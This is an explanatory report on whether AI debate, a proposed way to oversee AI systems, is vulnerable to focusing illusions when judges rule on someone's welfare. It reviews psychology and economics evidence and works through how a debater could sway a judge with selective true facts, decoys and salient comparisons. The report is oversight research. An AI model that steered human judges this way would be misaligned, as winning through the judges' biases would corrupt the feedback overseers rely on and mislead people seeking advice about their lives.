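# Focusing illusions in debate and AI-assisted judging

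## How AI debate works and why welfare questions are exposed

A focusing illusion occurs when a person judging a whole, such as how well someone's life is going, gives too much weight to whatever they are attending to. AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. When the question is about somebody's welfare, a debater has some control over which parts of that person's life the judge thinks about. A judge who gives those parts too much weight could pick that debater as the winner whether or not it is right. Nobody appears to have tested this in an AI debate. The evidence comes from related work, mostly the psychology of judgment and debate experiments on other kinds of question, and how far it applies here has to be inferred.

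### Why people need help judging AI

Developers train AI models partly on human approval. People score or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. This works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, it trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Lack of expertise is the obvious cause, but *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists limited attention and cognitive biases among the ways human raters introduce systematic error into training. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for the general problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors.

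Debate is one answer to this problem. Its proponents hope that a person who could not have found the flaw in a clever argument can still recognise it when an equally clever opponent points it out.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning. The same model can play both sides, much as Go programs learned by playing themselves. Because human judging is slow, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They also noted that after training, the system can give its opening answer without running the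 debate. Users would then receive answers shaped by whatever habits the judge rewarded, with no opponent to object.

In the 2018 version, the debaters choose their answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, one right and one wrong. Michael and colleagues did this with human debaters and hard reading questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters wrote their openings simultaneously and then took turns of up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be verified quotation from the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop or to take a small penalty and hear more. A debater's score was log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the judge finally put on that debater's answer. A debater scores −1 if the judge ends at 50% and about −0.15 if the judge ends at 90%. The truth affects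 the score only through what the judge comes to believe.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. In theory the judge doesn't need to, because if both debaters are strong, each picks the line of argument that matters most, and a single path through the tree of possible arguments is evidence about the whole tree.

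A missing passport suits debate unusually well because it rules out the trip. A single fact like that seldom settles questions about how a life will go. Somebody has to weigh many considerations, none of which overrides the others. Irving and colleagues recognised this difficulty and suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expected this to work perfectly where the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but were unsure about other cases.

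The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which this report calls the truth advantage. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the early question of whether it holds outside domains of easily fact-checkable statements. The arguments on both sides need their own section.

There is also a mathematical argument for debate, which treats the judge as a function H(q, x, y) that gives a yes or no after question q, Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can win if some x gets a yes against every possible reply, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). More rounds add more alternations of "some" and "every". With perfect players and a suitable judge, a debate of manageable length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory however long it runs. A judge who checks one expert's proof can settle only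 problems in NP, whose answers are quick to check. The theorem lets the designer choose H, but with a human judge, H is however people actually judge. If they overweight sunshine no matter what Bob replies, the verdict will too, even with perfect play.

In an experiment in the same paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake. The judge's accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% with debate. In the remaining 11.1% of debates, the dishonest program won using real pixels, and passing a 5 off as an 8 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels in the stroke, so the honest program could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had ink. A small classifier is a poor stand-in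 for a person, but the experiment shows that an interested party can mislead a judge with a predictable weakness by choosing which true evidence to show.

### Consultancy, the comparison condition

Experimenters test whether having an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system (or a person playing one) argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues had their consultant defend the wrong answer half the time and doubled its character limits, so that judges saw as much text per round as in a debate. When humans did the arguing, judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 did, accuracy did not differ between the two.

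They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, but it is also close to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer an "open" version in which the consultant argues for its own answer, because forcing it to argue for a false one can make the baseline look worse than it is. Against that fairer baseline, debate improved AI judges' verdicts in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for people and mixed results for weaker models. The questions in these studies were about code, logic puzzles, fiction and scientific discoveries,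 where the experimenters could look up the right answer.

### Welfare judgments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as how well a person's life is going for that person, which is separate from whether the life is admirable or useful to others. A welfare judgment is an estimate of well-being, for a life as it is or as it would be if something changed. One of the encyclopedia's examples of such a change is taking a highly paid job many miles from friends and family.

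Institutions make such judgments constantly. A social worker has to decide whether a man with dementia would be better off in a care home or in his own flat with visits. A court that awards compensation for lost hearing puts a figure on how much worse the claimant's life has become. Governments make these judgments at scale. According to the OECD's guidelines, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), over half of its member countries have built people's reports of their own well-being into national initiatives, and some analysts use such data to supplement cost-benefit analysis. AI assistants face similar questions when users ask whether to change jobs or move house. If developers used debate to train systems for any of this work, the judge would be ruling on welfare.

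In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the most detailed safety argument for debate, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider only technical AI research. They exclude anything that involves value judgements, partly because they expect human bias to be less systematic in technical research. A focusing attack on welfare questions is therefore not an objection to their sketch as written, but it is an objection to extending debate to the questions they excluded, which include much of what people would want advice about.

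### Why the right answer is hard to check

The example from here on is an older woman who lives in a grey northern town, a short walk from her children and grandchildren. The question is whether she should move to a sunny coast or stay near her family.

Suppose she moves, and a year later three researchers try to find out whether she chose well. The first asks how satisfied she is with her life, and she answers eight out of ten because she finally did what she had always talked about doing. The OECD calls this measure life evaluation, and close to 90% of its member countries had used it in national surveys by 2023. The second researcher has her record her mood through the day and finds that she spends long, flat afternoons alone. The third uses a list of things that make a life good, such as health and close relationships, and gives her a lower score because she no longer sees her grandchildren,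 whether or not she minds. None of the researchers has made a mistake, and for a different woman the three results might be reversed.

Each of them has respectable support. The standard philosophical classification, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit, has three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, the best life is the happiest one; on desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires; and on objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people. Life satisfaction is not a separate category. *Life satisfaction theories* remarks that social scientists like this standard but philosophers barely discuss it, and argues that it is a kind of desire theory.

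Before the move, no records exist, so the judge has only forecasts. Asking the woman herself helps less than it might seem, because her testimony may already be wrong before the debate begins. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, argue that people make systematic errors in forecasting their own experience because they underestimate adaptation, the fading of a change's effect as they get used to it, and are subject to the focusing illusion.

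Even though the standards disagree, an attack can still lead a judge away from a right answer. Under any one standard, weather contributes a particular amount to how well her life goes, and a judge who gives it more has made an error. The disagreement causes a more practical problem for experimenters, who have to choose a standard in advance and then wait for the life to happen before scoring the verdict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the dilemma: with a source of truth, one could train on it directly, and without one, nobody can measure whether the debate came out right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) staged debates on questions for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a ground truth. Such a design can show which debater persuaded the judge, but not which one deserved to.

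### What a successful attack requires

In a debate on the coast-or-family question, the debater assigned the coast talks only about the weather. It describes the hours of sunshine, the January afternoons warm enough to sit outside, and the pavements that never ice over. Every sentence is true, so the opponent has nothing to refute. The weather becomes the focal aspect, the feature the debater has drawn the judge's attention to. The judge pictures the woman in the sun and forgets to consider who will have lunch with her.

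Three neighbouring effects are easy to confuse with this one:

- Anchoring is the pull of a first number or claim on later estimates, as when "300 sunny days" drags up a guess about rainfall-free weekends.
- Framing changes a choice by rewording the same facts, as when "near family" becomes "tied to family".
- Lying asserts something false, which an opponent can expose.

For the weather speech to work as an attack on debate, four things have to be true.

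1. The judge has the illusion: attention to one aspect of a life raises its weight above what it deserves.
2. A debater can trigger the illusion with the statements that the rules allow.
3. The opponent cannot cancel it, whether by describing what the speech left out or by naming the trick.
4. Training rewards it, so that debaters who use it become more common.

In a consultancy the third condition holds automatically because there is no opponent, so any protection that debate offers over a lone adviser has to come from the opponent. The fourth condition separates judge hacking, which is winning through a judge's predictable errors, from an occasional lucky win. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. A focusing illusion is systematic if it is as regular as its name implies.

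Which questions a judge gets wrong may matter more than how many. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. A small ε is reassuring if μ describes the questions that people normally face. But trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge, and could steer the argument towards those the judge gets wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI-written research, where training for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If debaters are trained for human approval, a judge who weighs lives sensibly in 99% of cases could repeatedly face the other 1%.

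## What the focusing illusion is and how good the evidence is

The weather speech can work only if attending to one aspect of a life makes a judge give that aspect too much weight. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, named this error the focusing illusion and tested for it with a question much like the one about the northern town and the coast. In most of these studies, the benchmark for whether a weight is too large is what people who live with the circumstance report about their own lives.

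### The California study

Schkade and Kahneman wanted to know how well people can predict the effect of a different climate on the well-being of future generations. Survey firms recruited 1,993 undergraduates, about 500 each from Michigan, Ohio State, UCLA and UC Irvine. Schkade and Kahneman randomly assigned each student to one of two conditions. In the self condition, students rated their satisfaction with their own life overall, from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied), and then with 11 aspects of it, such as job prospects and winter weather. In the other condition, they made the same ratings for a student "with your values and interests" at one of the other universities. All students also rated, from 1 to 5, how important each aspect was to the well-being of the person they were rating.

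Californians and Midwesterners were about equally satisfied with their lives, with averages 0.01 points apart after adjustment for demographic differences. But Midwesterners predicted that a student like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians predicted a gap of 0.64. The table gives the Californian average minus the Midwestern average for some of the ratings.

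| Satisfaction with | Residents' own ratings | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

The students correctly predicted that Californians like their weather more, but wrongly expected this to make them more satisfied with their lives. They also overestimated how much culture matters. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that Los Angeles does have more culture than Ann Arbor, but that residents often see their local attractions only when friends visit.

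The error was modest, about 0.3 of a standard deviation. An error of that size would change a judge's verdict only when the two options were otherwise fairly close, but they may well be close on a question that needs a debate.

The study also differs from the woman's case. None of the students moved, so the residents' ratings are only indirect evidence of how moving would affect someone. People in each region may compare their lives with their neighbours', in which case equal averages could hide a real difference. Schkade and Kahneman worded the instructions to keep students from dwelling on facts such as where their parents lived, whereas the woman's main reason not to move is where her family lives. The study therefore doesn't show whether the students would still have overweighted sunshine if getting it had meant leaving their family.

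### Mentioning the weather and contrasting it

Two further analyses bear on whether climate caused the error. In the first, Schkade and Kahneman averaged the importance ratings for five climate-related aspects. The average was 3.28 among students rating someone in a different region and 3.06 among those rating someone in their own, a small but statistically clear difference. Students overall considered climate less important than jobs, study, money, safety and social life. A judge swayed by climate might therefore still give a sensible-looking list of priorities when asked.

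The second was a mediation analysis, which checks whether one variable can account statistically for the effect of another. Schkade and Kahneman first predicted overall satisfaction from region alone. Region had a strong effect, with an F statistic of 26.6 (a larger F is stronger evidence of a difference). They then added the students' ratings of one aspect at a time. Adding winter weather reduced the F for region to 0.2, and adding cultural opportunities reduced it to 0.1, so either could account for the predicted gap. Adding job prospects reduced it only to 9.9, and adding natural beauty, which they had counted as climate-related, reduced it only to 13.1.

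The mediation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a halo effect could also produce it. A student who thinks California is wonderful may give high ratings to its weather, its museums and life there in general without reasoning from one to another. Schkade and Kahneman concede that a halo effect may have influenced some of the ratings. The halo effect can't be the whole explanation, because the same students expected California to be less safe.

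Schkade and Kahneman also tried to direct the students' attention to climate. They told half the students that the survey was about student well-being across the country, and the other half that it was about the effect of climate on well-being. The second group rated climate no more important than the first did. Schkade and Kahneman concluded that people don't think about climate when they evaluate their own lives, even after a mild prompt.

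Asking about a different region did raise the importance of climate, although the questions never asked for a comparison. A student in Michigan who had to imagine life at UCLA presumably thought about how Los Angeles differs from Ann Arbor. This suggests that merely mentioning sunshine may have little effect on the judge, and that contrasting the sunny coast with the grey town may have more. In the woman's case, the question already compares two places, so the judge may be thinking about the weather before either debater speaks.

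However, a line about a survey's topic is a very weak prompt, and a vivid speech about January afternoons might work where that line failed. Schkade and Kahneman expected persuaders to exploit the illusion. They gave the examples of politicians who announce small initiatives with great fanfare and messages telling people that a new car or hair colour will make them happier, but tested neither.

### The paraplegia survey and the dating question

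The same article reports a small survey about people with paraplegia. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often such a person would be in a good or a bad mood, and whether they had ever known someone with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia estimated that the person would be in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% for bad moods and 53% for good ones. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that a stranger imagines the disability filling the person's whole life, while a friend has seen the rest of it. But they did not ask anyone with paraplegia, so the survey shows only that the two groups of students disagreed. Friends may also have other reasons to believe that someone they care about is happy.

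Their other example, the dating study, has become a standard illustration of the illusion. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost uncorrelated. Schkade and Kahneman give the correlation as .12, but Schwarz and Strack, two of the original experimenters, give it as −.12 in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (1999). When the dating question came first, the correlation was .66.

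Schwarz and Strack explain this by arguing that people have no stored figure for how satisfied they are. They construct one when asked, using whatever comes to mind easily, such as a topic they have just discussed, and stop searching once they have enough to answer. A related study found a similar effect for marriage. Marital satisfaction correlated .32 with life satisfaction when the life-satisfaction question came first and .67 when it came second. When the experimenters asked about work and leisure as well as marriage before the life-satisfaction question, the correlation was only .46. This last condition is the closest these experiments come to a debate in which an opponent brings up other parts of a person's life.

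The effect also depended on how people understood the question. When the experimenters announced that two questions about well-being were coming, the correlations fell to .15 for dating and .18 for marriage, even though the specific question still came first. Respondents apparently took the general question to exclude what they had just reported.

Even taken at face value, a higher correlation is only indirect evidence of an illusion. It suggests that students drew on their dating lives when they judged their happiness, but it can't show that they gave dating too much weight, because nobody knows what the correct correlation is.

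### Whether question order really matters

The question-order results have not held up well. In *Many Labs 2*, a project in which many laboratories repeated published experiments, Klein and colleagues (2018) reran the marriage study with a question about the respondent's relationship. The replication had 7,460 participants, compared with 100 in the original. The correlation was .38 when the relationship question came first and .44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. In the original, no other tasks came before the two questions, so the fairest comparison may be with the 470 people who answered them at the start of the session. For them the correlation was .41 in either order. The project did not include the dating study.

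According to Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, Schimmack and Oishi (2005) had already run several order experiments and failed to reproduce the large differences. They also combined the existing studies in a meta-analysis and found that most showed only small effects. *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, a later post on Schimmack's blog, Replication Index, reanalyses the same data with a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. The corrected effect is close to zero, and the results from Strack and Schwarz are outliers. Schimmack is a party to the dispute and the post is polemical, but the Many Labs result points the same way.

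Schimmack and Oishi also argued that question order should matter little. People nearly always consider their health and relationships when they judge their lives, so reminding them adds nothing. They rarely consider the weather or the buses because they think these things are irrelevant to how satisfied they are, and a reminder doesn't change their minds. This fits the failed climate prompt. If the argument carried over to debate, a debater would gain little by mentioning either sunshine or grandchildren.

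Schimmack and Oishi's point may not apply to debate judges, because it concerns people who judge their own lives and know what matters to them before anyone asks. A debate judge has to imagine a stranger's life from what the debaters describe. The dating study and others like it also asked people about their own lives, so their failure to replicate weakens the case for a focusing attack less than it might seem to. The California study had people predict somebody else's satisfaction, which is closer to what the judge does.

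Order effects may also vary between populations. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues (2014) found that Americans gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the best parts of their lives, especially after answering questions about the separate parts.

Lucas sees a wider problem with research on how passing influences change how satisfied people say they are. Experiments on mood had an average of 11 participants per condition and often reported very large effects. When Lucas and others ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large, the average effect was less than a tenth of the original. Another study, of almost a million Americans, found that the day's weather made no detectable difference to life satisfaction.

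One striking exception comes from Gallup, the polling company, which surveys about 1,000 Americans a day and asks them to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). In early 2009 it randomly chose half of them to answer political questions first. Deaton (2012), in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, found that these questions lowered the average score by about 0.6 of a rung. For comparison, unemployed people score about 0.8 of a rung below people in full-time work. About 16 questions later, people who had answered the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to be satisfied with their standard of living.

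In April 2009, Gallup added what it calls a "re-orienting" question, asking these respondents whether they were satisfied with their personal lives, after the political questions and before the ladder question. The difference fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1. If a debater's speech worked in the same way, an opponent might be able to cancel the effect with a single remark, but an interviewer's neutral question is very different from a contest between two advocates.

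This may not have been a focusing illusion. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that asking people about the direction of the country lowered their evaluation of their lives only if they disapproved of that direction. Those who disapproved may have counted the state of the country as part of how their lives were going, or the question may have annoyed them. Lucas considers the mechanism unsettled. Either way, the Gallup result complicates the lesson of the climate prompt, because telling people that a survey was about climate had no effect, but asking them to judge something they resented had a large effect.

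### Income and other circumstances

The income studies resemble a debate judge's task more closely, because they compare people's predictions about other lives with reports from those who live them. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2006), in *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?*, asked working women in Texas how much of the previous day they had spent in a bad mood, and how much time people in various circumstances typically spend in one. They guessed 58% for people with household incomes under $20,000 and 26% for people with incomes over $100,000. Women with those incomes reported 32% and 20%. The predicted gap was therefore 32 percentage points, while the reported gap was about 12.

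The income groups were small, with 64 women on low incomes and 59 on high ones, but the same pattern appeared for other circumstances. Respondents predicted that people without health insurance and people closely supervised at work would spend far more time in a bad mood than they reported. They guessed that women over 40 who lived alone would be in a bad mood 41% of the time. Those women reported 21%, slightly less than the 23% that married women reported.

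That last result suggests that the debater arguing for family could also use the illusion. A judge who hears about the woman's long, flat afternoons on the coast may exaggerate how bad they are, just as a judge who hears about the sunshine may exaggerate how good it is. The comparison is loose, because the women in Texas had jobs and had not just moved away from their grandchildren. Still, if both debaters trigger the illusion, the effects won't necessarily cancel out, and the result could depend on which debater has the more vivid material.

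An independent team confirmed part of the income result. In *From wealth to well-being?*, Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009) asked 429 Americans to rate their own lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and to predict the rating of someone at each of ten income levels. Their predictions were fairly accurate for incomes of $90,000 and above, but for incomes of $55,000 and below they predicted much less satisfaction than people with those incomes reported. In a second sample of 315, people made the same mistake when they imagined themselves at each level.

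It isn't obvious why a focusing illusion would affect predictions about low incomes but have little effect on those about high ones. Aknin and colleagues suggest that people may fear losing income more than they look forward to gaining it. If that is the reason, debaters may find it easier to exaggerate a loss than a benefit. The people on low incomes in such samples may also have been unusually well off in other ways, as students and retirees often are. Aknin and colleagues thought this unlikely, because ages varied about as much in their lowest income groups as in the others.

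Kahneman and colleagues also claimed in 2006 that income has little to do with how people feel from moment to moment. Among 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, household income correlated .32 with life satisfaction but only .06 with happiness averaged over the episodes of a day. In the abstract of the published version, they call the belief that high income goes with good mood "widespread but mostly illusory".

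That claim now looks too strong. In 2010 Kahneman and Deaton reported that mood improves with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth later found no such limit in data from people who recorded their feelings during the day. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) worked together to find out why the results differed, and concluded that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. For everyone else it keeps rising with income, and among the happiest people it rises faster at higher incomes.

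If money improves people's moods more than Kahneman and colleagues thought, then people who expect it to matter are also less mistaken. The evidence that people misjudge the effect of low incomes still holds, because it comes from comparing people's predictions with reported moods, and Aknin and colleagues found the same error with a different measure. But any claim that a judge gives something too much weight depends on an estimate of its true effect, and the estimate for money changed after 17 years.

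### Attention and neglected adaptation

Researchers offer two main explanations for why people exaggerate the effect of a circumstance. The first is that people think about a circumstance more when they imagine it than when they live in it. Someone imagining life on the coast thinks about the sun, whereas someone who lives there spends most of the day thinking about other things, such as lunch or a sore knee. The second is that people overlook adaptation. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people who try to imagine *being* paraplegic instead imagine *becoming* paraplegic, and so assume that the following years will be like the terrible first weeks.

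The focusing illusion is related to adaptation, since one way of adapting to a circumstance is to stop thinking about it, but the illusion can occur without adaptation. Midwestern students had not grown to like their winters, which they rated about four points lower than Californians rated theirs. They were dissatisfied with the weather but no less satisfied with their lives than the Californians were. The predictors overestimated how much the weather matters, and they would have done so even if they had known that nobody gets used to the cold.

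Other findings could come from either cause. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study in which Loewenstein and Frederick (1997) asked one group how various changes would affect their well-being over the next ten years, and another group how matching changes had affected them over the past ten. The first group expected the changes to matter much more than the second group thought they had. The first group may have overlooked everything else the next decade would contain, or failed to foresee that they would get used to the changes.

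An opponent in a debate would have to answer the two errors differently. If the judge has forgotten the rest of the woman's life, the opponent can describe it, just as defocusing exercises make people think about what they have left out. If the judge imagines that every month on the coast will feel like the first, the opponent needs to present evidence of how people feel several years after such a move.

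### Losses that last

Adaptation is often incomplete, and in those cases a judge who expects a large and lasting harm is right. Lucas (2007), an earlier study by the same psychologist, followed people in two large national panels before and after they acquired a long-term disability. Their life satisfaction dropped by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years. By comparison, the error in the California study was about 0.3. There is evidence of greater recovery in mental well-being, but not of full recovery after a severe disability. *Charting the internal landscape*, a study of what explains life satisfaction, lists disability, divorce and layoffs as events that can have substantial and lasting effects.

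How much people adapt depends partly on which standard of welfare the judge applies. Deaton reports that people's emotions adapt to their circumstances more than their evaluations of their lives do. Kahneman and others had expected the opposite when they first compared the two. So a debater could truthfully say that people who suffer a certain loss are in almost normal spirits a few years later, even though those people still rate their lives much lower than they did before the loss.

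This gives the debaters another way to mislead. A debater assigned the harmful option could cite the research on adaptation and tell the judge that people get used to nearly everything. A judge who has learned about the focusing illusion and is on guard against exaggeration would be more likely to believe this claim. Schkade and Kahneman end their article by warning readers that whatever they focus on will matter less than they expect. They add in a footnote that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important. The judge can't tell from the warning alone whether the woman's grandchildren are one of those things.

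## How the choice of comparison changes the weights a judge applies

In the California study, telling students that a survey was about climate did not make climate more important to them, but asking them to rate life in another region did. Economists have since built models in which comparisons have this effect because people give more weight to an aspect when the options differ more on it. If these models are right, a debater who can choose what the judge compares also has some control over how much weight the judge gives each aspect.

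### The focusing model

The simplest such model comes from Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013). They describe each option as a list of aspects. Someone without any bias would add up an option's value on every aspect:

U(c) = Σₖ uₖ(cₖ)

Here uₖ(cₖ) is the value of option c on aspect k. Kőszegi and Szeidl assume that people instead add up weighted values:

Ũ(c, C) = Σₖ gₖ · uₖ(cₖ), where gₖ = g(Δₖ(C))

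C is the set of options the person has in mind, and Δₖ(C) is the gap between the best and the worst of them on aspect k. The function g increases with this gap. They assume that welfare follows the unweighted formula, because the comparison affects what people choose but not how they experience it afterwards.

Besides the California study, Kőszegi and Szeidl cite research by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert on university dormitories. New students expected their happiness to depend heavily on features that varied a lot between dormitories, such as location, and little on social life, which varied less. The happiness of students who had lived in the dormitories showed no such pattern. Kőszegi and Szeidl knew of no direct evidence for the exact form of their weights, so their model is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

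The woman's choice, with invented numbers, shows how the model works. Suppose the coast is better by 3 on climate, and staying is better by 0.4 on each of ten everyday aspects, such as lunch with her daughter, a doctor who knows her and a neighbour with a spare key. Staying is then better by 1 overall. Now suppose the judge gives each aspect a weight equal to the gap.

| | Coast's lead on climate | Staying's lead on ten everyday aspects | Verdict |
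|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 3 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | Stay, by 1 |
| Weight equal to the gap | 3 × 3 = 9 | 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | Move, by 7.4 |

Setting the weight equal to the gap is a strong assumption, because climate then counts 7.5 times as heavily as each everyday aspect. But a much milder bias would also change the verdict. The judge picks the coast whenever 3 × g(3) is greater than 4 × g(0.4), that is, when the weight on climate is more than a third higher than the weight on each of the others. If staying led by 0.8 on each everyday aspect instead, climate would need about 2.7 times their weight for the judge to pick the coast. A small distortion can therefore change the verdict only when the options are close.

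Kőszegi and Szeidl call this the bias toward concentration. Their example is a laptop that costs either $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months, a total of $936. Paying now is cheaper, but the buyer may choose the instalments because the one large payment gets more weight than any of the small ones. The bias disappears if the choice is between $899 now and $936 in a month, because each option then has a single payment and the larger one gets more weight.

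Sunshine is a single large advantage, while the benefits of living near family are scattered through the week, so in this example the model favours the debater arguing for the coast. It would favour the other side if the main drawback of moving were that the woman would miss her last years with a dying sister, and the coast offered a dozen small pleasures, because staying would then have the concentrated advantage. In both cases the model favours the side with the concentrated advantage, whether or not that side is right.

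A debater might also widen a range by bringing in a place nobody has proposed. Kőszegi and Szeidl allow for this, noting that a shop can affect a customer's focus by pointing out an item's regular price. Suppose the debater describes a town even greyer than the woman's, which raises the range on climate from 3 to 5. The coast's lead over her own town is still 3, but with a weight of 5 it now contributes 15 instead of 9. This works only if the judge takes the extra town seriously enough to compare it with the others, and Kőszegi and Szeidl expect people to ignore options that are bad in every way.

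### The salience model

In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013), an aspect attracts attention when an option's value on it is far from the average of the options under comparison. The same economists applied the idea to courts in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* (2015), where they give this example of a salience function:

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (|a| + |ā|)

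Here a is the option's value on one aspect and ā is the average. In the two-aspect version, a number δ between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the less salient aspect loses. If the two aspects should count equally, the salient one gets a weight of 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.5, these weights are two-thirds and one-third.

Bordalo and colleagues illustrate this with a French wine that is worth $30 to a buyer and an Australian one that is worth $20. In a shop they cost $20 and $10, so an unbiased buyer would be indifferent. But the prices differ proportionally more than the qualities do, so the buyer concentrates on price and takes the Australian wine. A restaurant charges $40 more for each, making the prices $60 and $50. The French wine still costs $10 more, but that difference is now proportionally smaller than the difference in quality, so the buyer concentrates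 on quality and orders the French wine.

Because salience depends on proportions, a debater could make the same difference look larger by choosing where to measure it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the coast gets six hours of sun a day in January and the northern town gets two, while in July they get twelve and eight. The difference is four hours in both months, but by the formula above, the coast's sunshine has a salience of 0.2 in January and 0.09 in July. On the salience model, a debater who wants the difference to look larger should therefore talk about January. The focusing model would give the two months the same weight if every hour of sun were equally valuable.

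The models also disagree about decoys, which are inferior options that make another option look better. Bordalo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky in which Stanford undergraduates advised an imaginary client who had accused a university of sex discrimination. Some students compared a settlement offering an affirmative action plan with one offering a public admission of guilt and $45,000, and half recommended the second. Other students also saw a third offer, an admission of guilt and a $35,000 donation to the client's favourite charity, and 76% of them recommended the $45,000 settlement. The third offer was plainly worse than the second, since the client could take the $45,000, donate $35,000 herself and keep $10,000.

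According to the salience model, the smaller sum made the $45,000 stand out. The focusing model predicts no change, because $35,000 lies between nothing and $45,000 and so doesn't widen the range. The result favours the salience model, at least for decoys of this kind. In the woman's case, the debater could make the coastal town seem less remote by mentioning a second one that is just as sunny but twice as far from her family.

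### Damages and settlements

Bordalo and colleagues argue that real judges are subject to these effects because they constantly compare cases. In their account of damages, a judge weighs the injured person's loss L against the cost C to the defendant, and an unbiased judge sets C equal to L. Suppose the judge is reminded of a case in which a defendant bore a cost C′ for a loss L′. If the award is generous by that standard, the defendant's cost stands out and the judge lowers the award, whereas if it is low, the loss stands out and the judge raises the award. The judge then awards L × C′/L′, though never less than δL or more than L/δ.

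Two experiments fit the direction of this prediction. Federal magistrate judges who had to rule on a meritless claim that a man's disabling injury was worth less than $75,000 then awarded 29% less than other judges did. In a study of people eligible for jury service, the median punitive award against a car company was $1 million, but $3.5 million when participants learned that the company had considered and rejected a safer design. The effect sizes fit less well, because the model, taken literally, needs a δ of about 0.7 for the judges' result and about 0.3 for the jurors'. Both values could be right, since the participants and the types of award were different, but the model then gives little indication of how far a given comparison would move a new judge.

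There are other explanations. The researchers who ran the first experiment thought the claim had made judges consider that damages might be unusually low, and the researcher who ran the second thought jurors were outraged. Bordalo and colleagues accept that both explanations have merit. If they are right that salience also contributes, anchoring and the focusing illusion may share a cause, and a debater who mentions "300 sunny days" may produce both effects at once.

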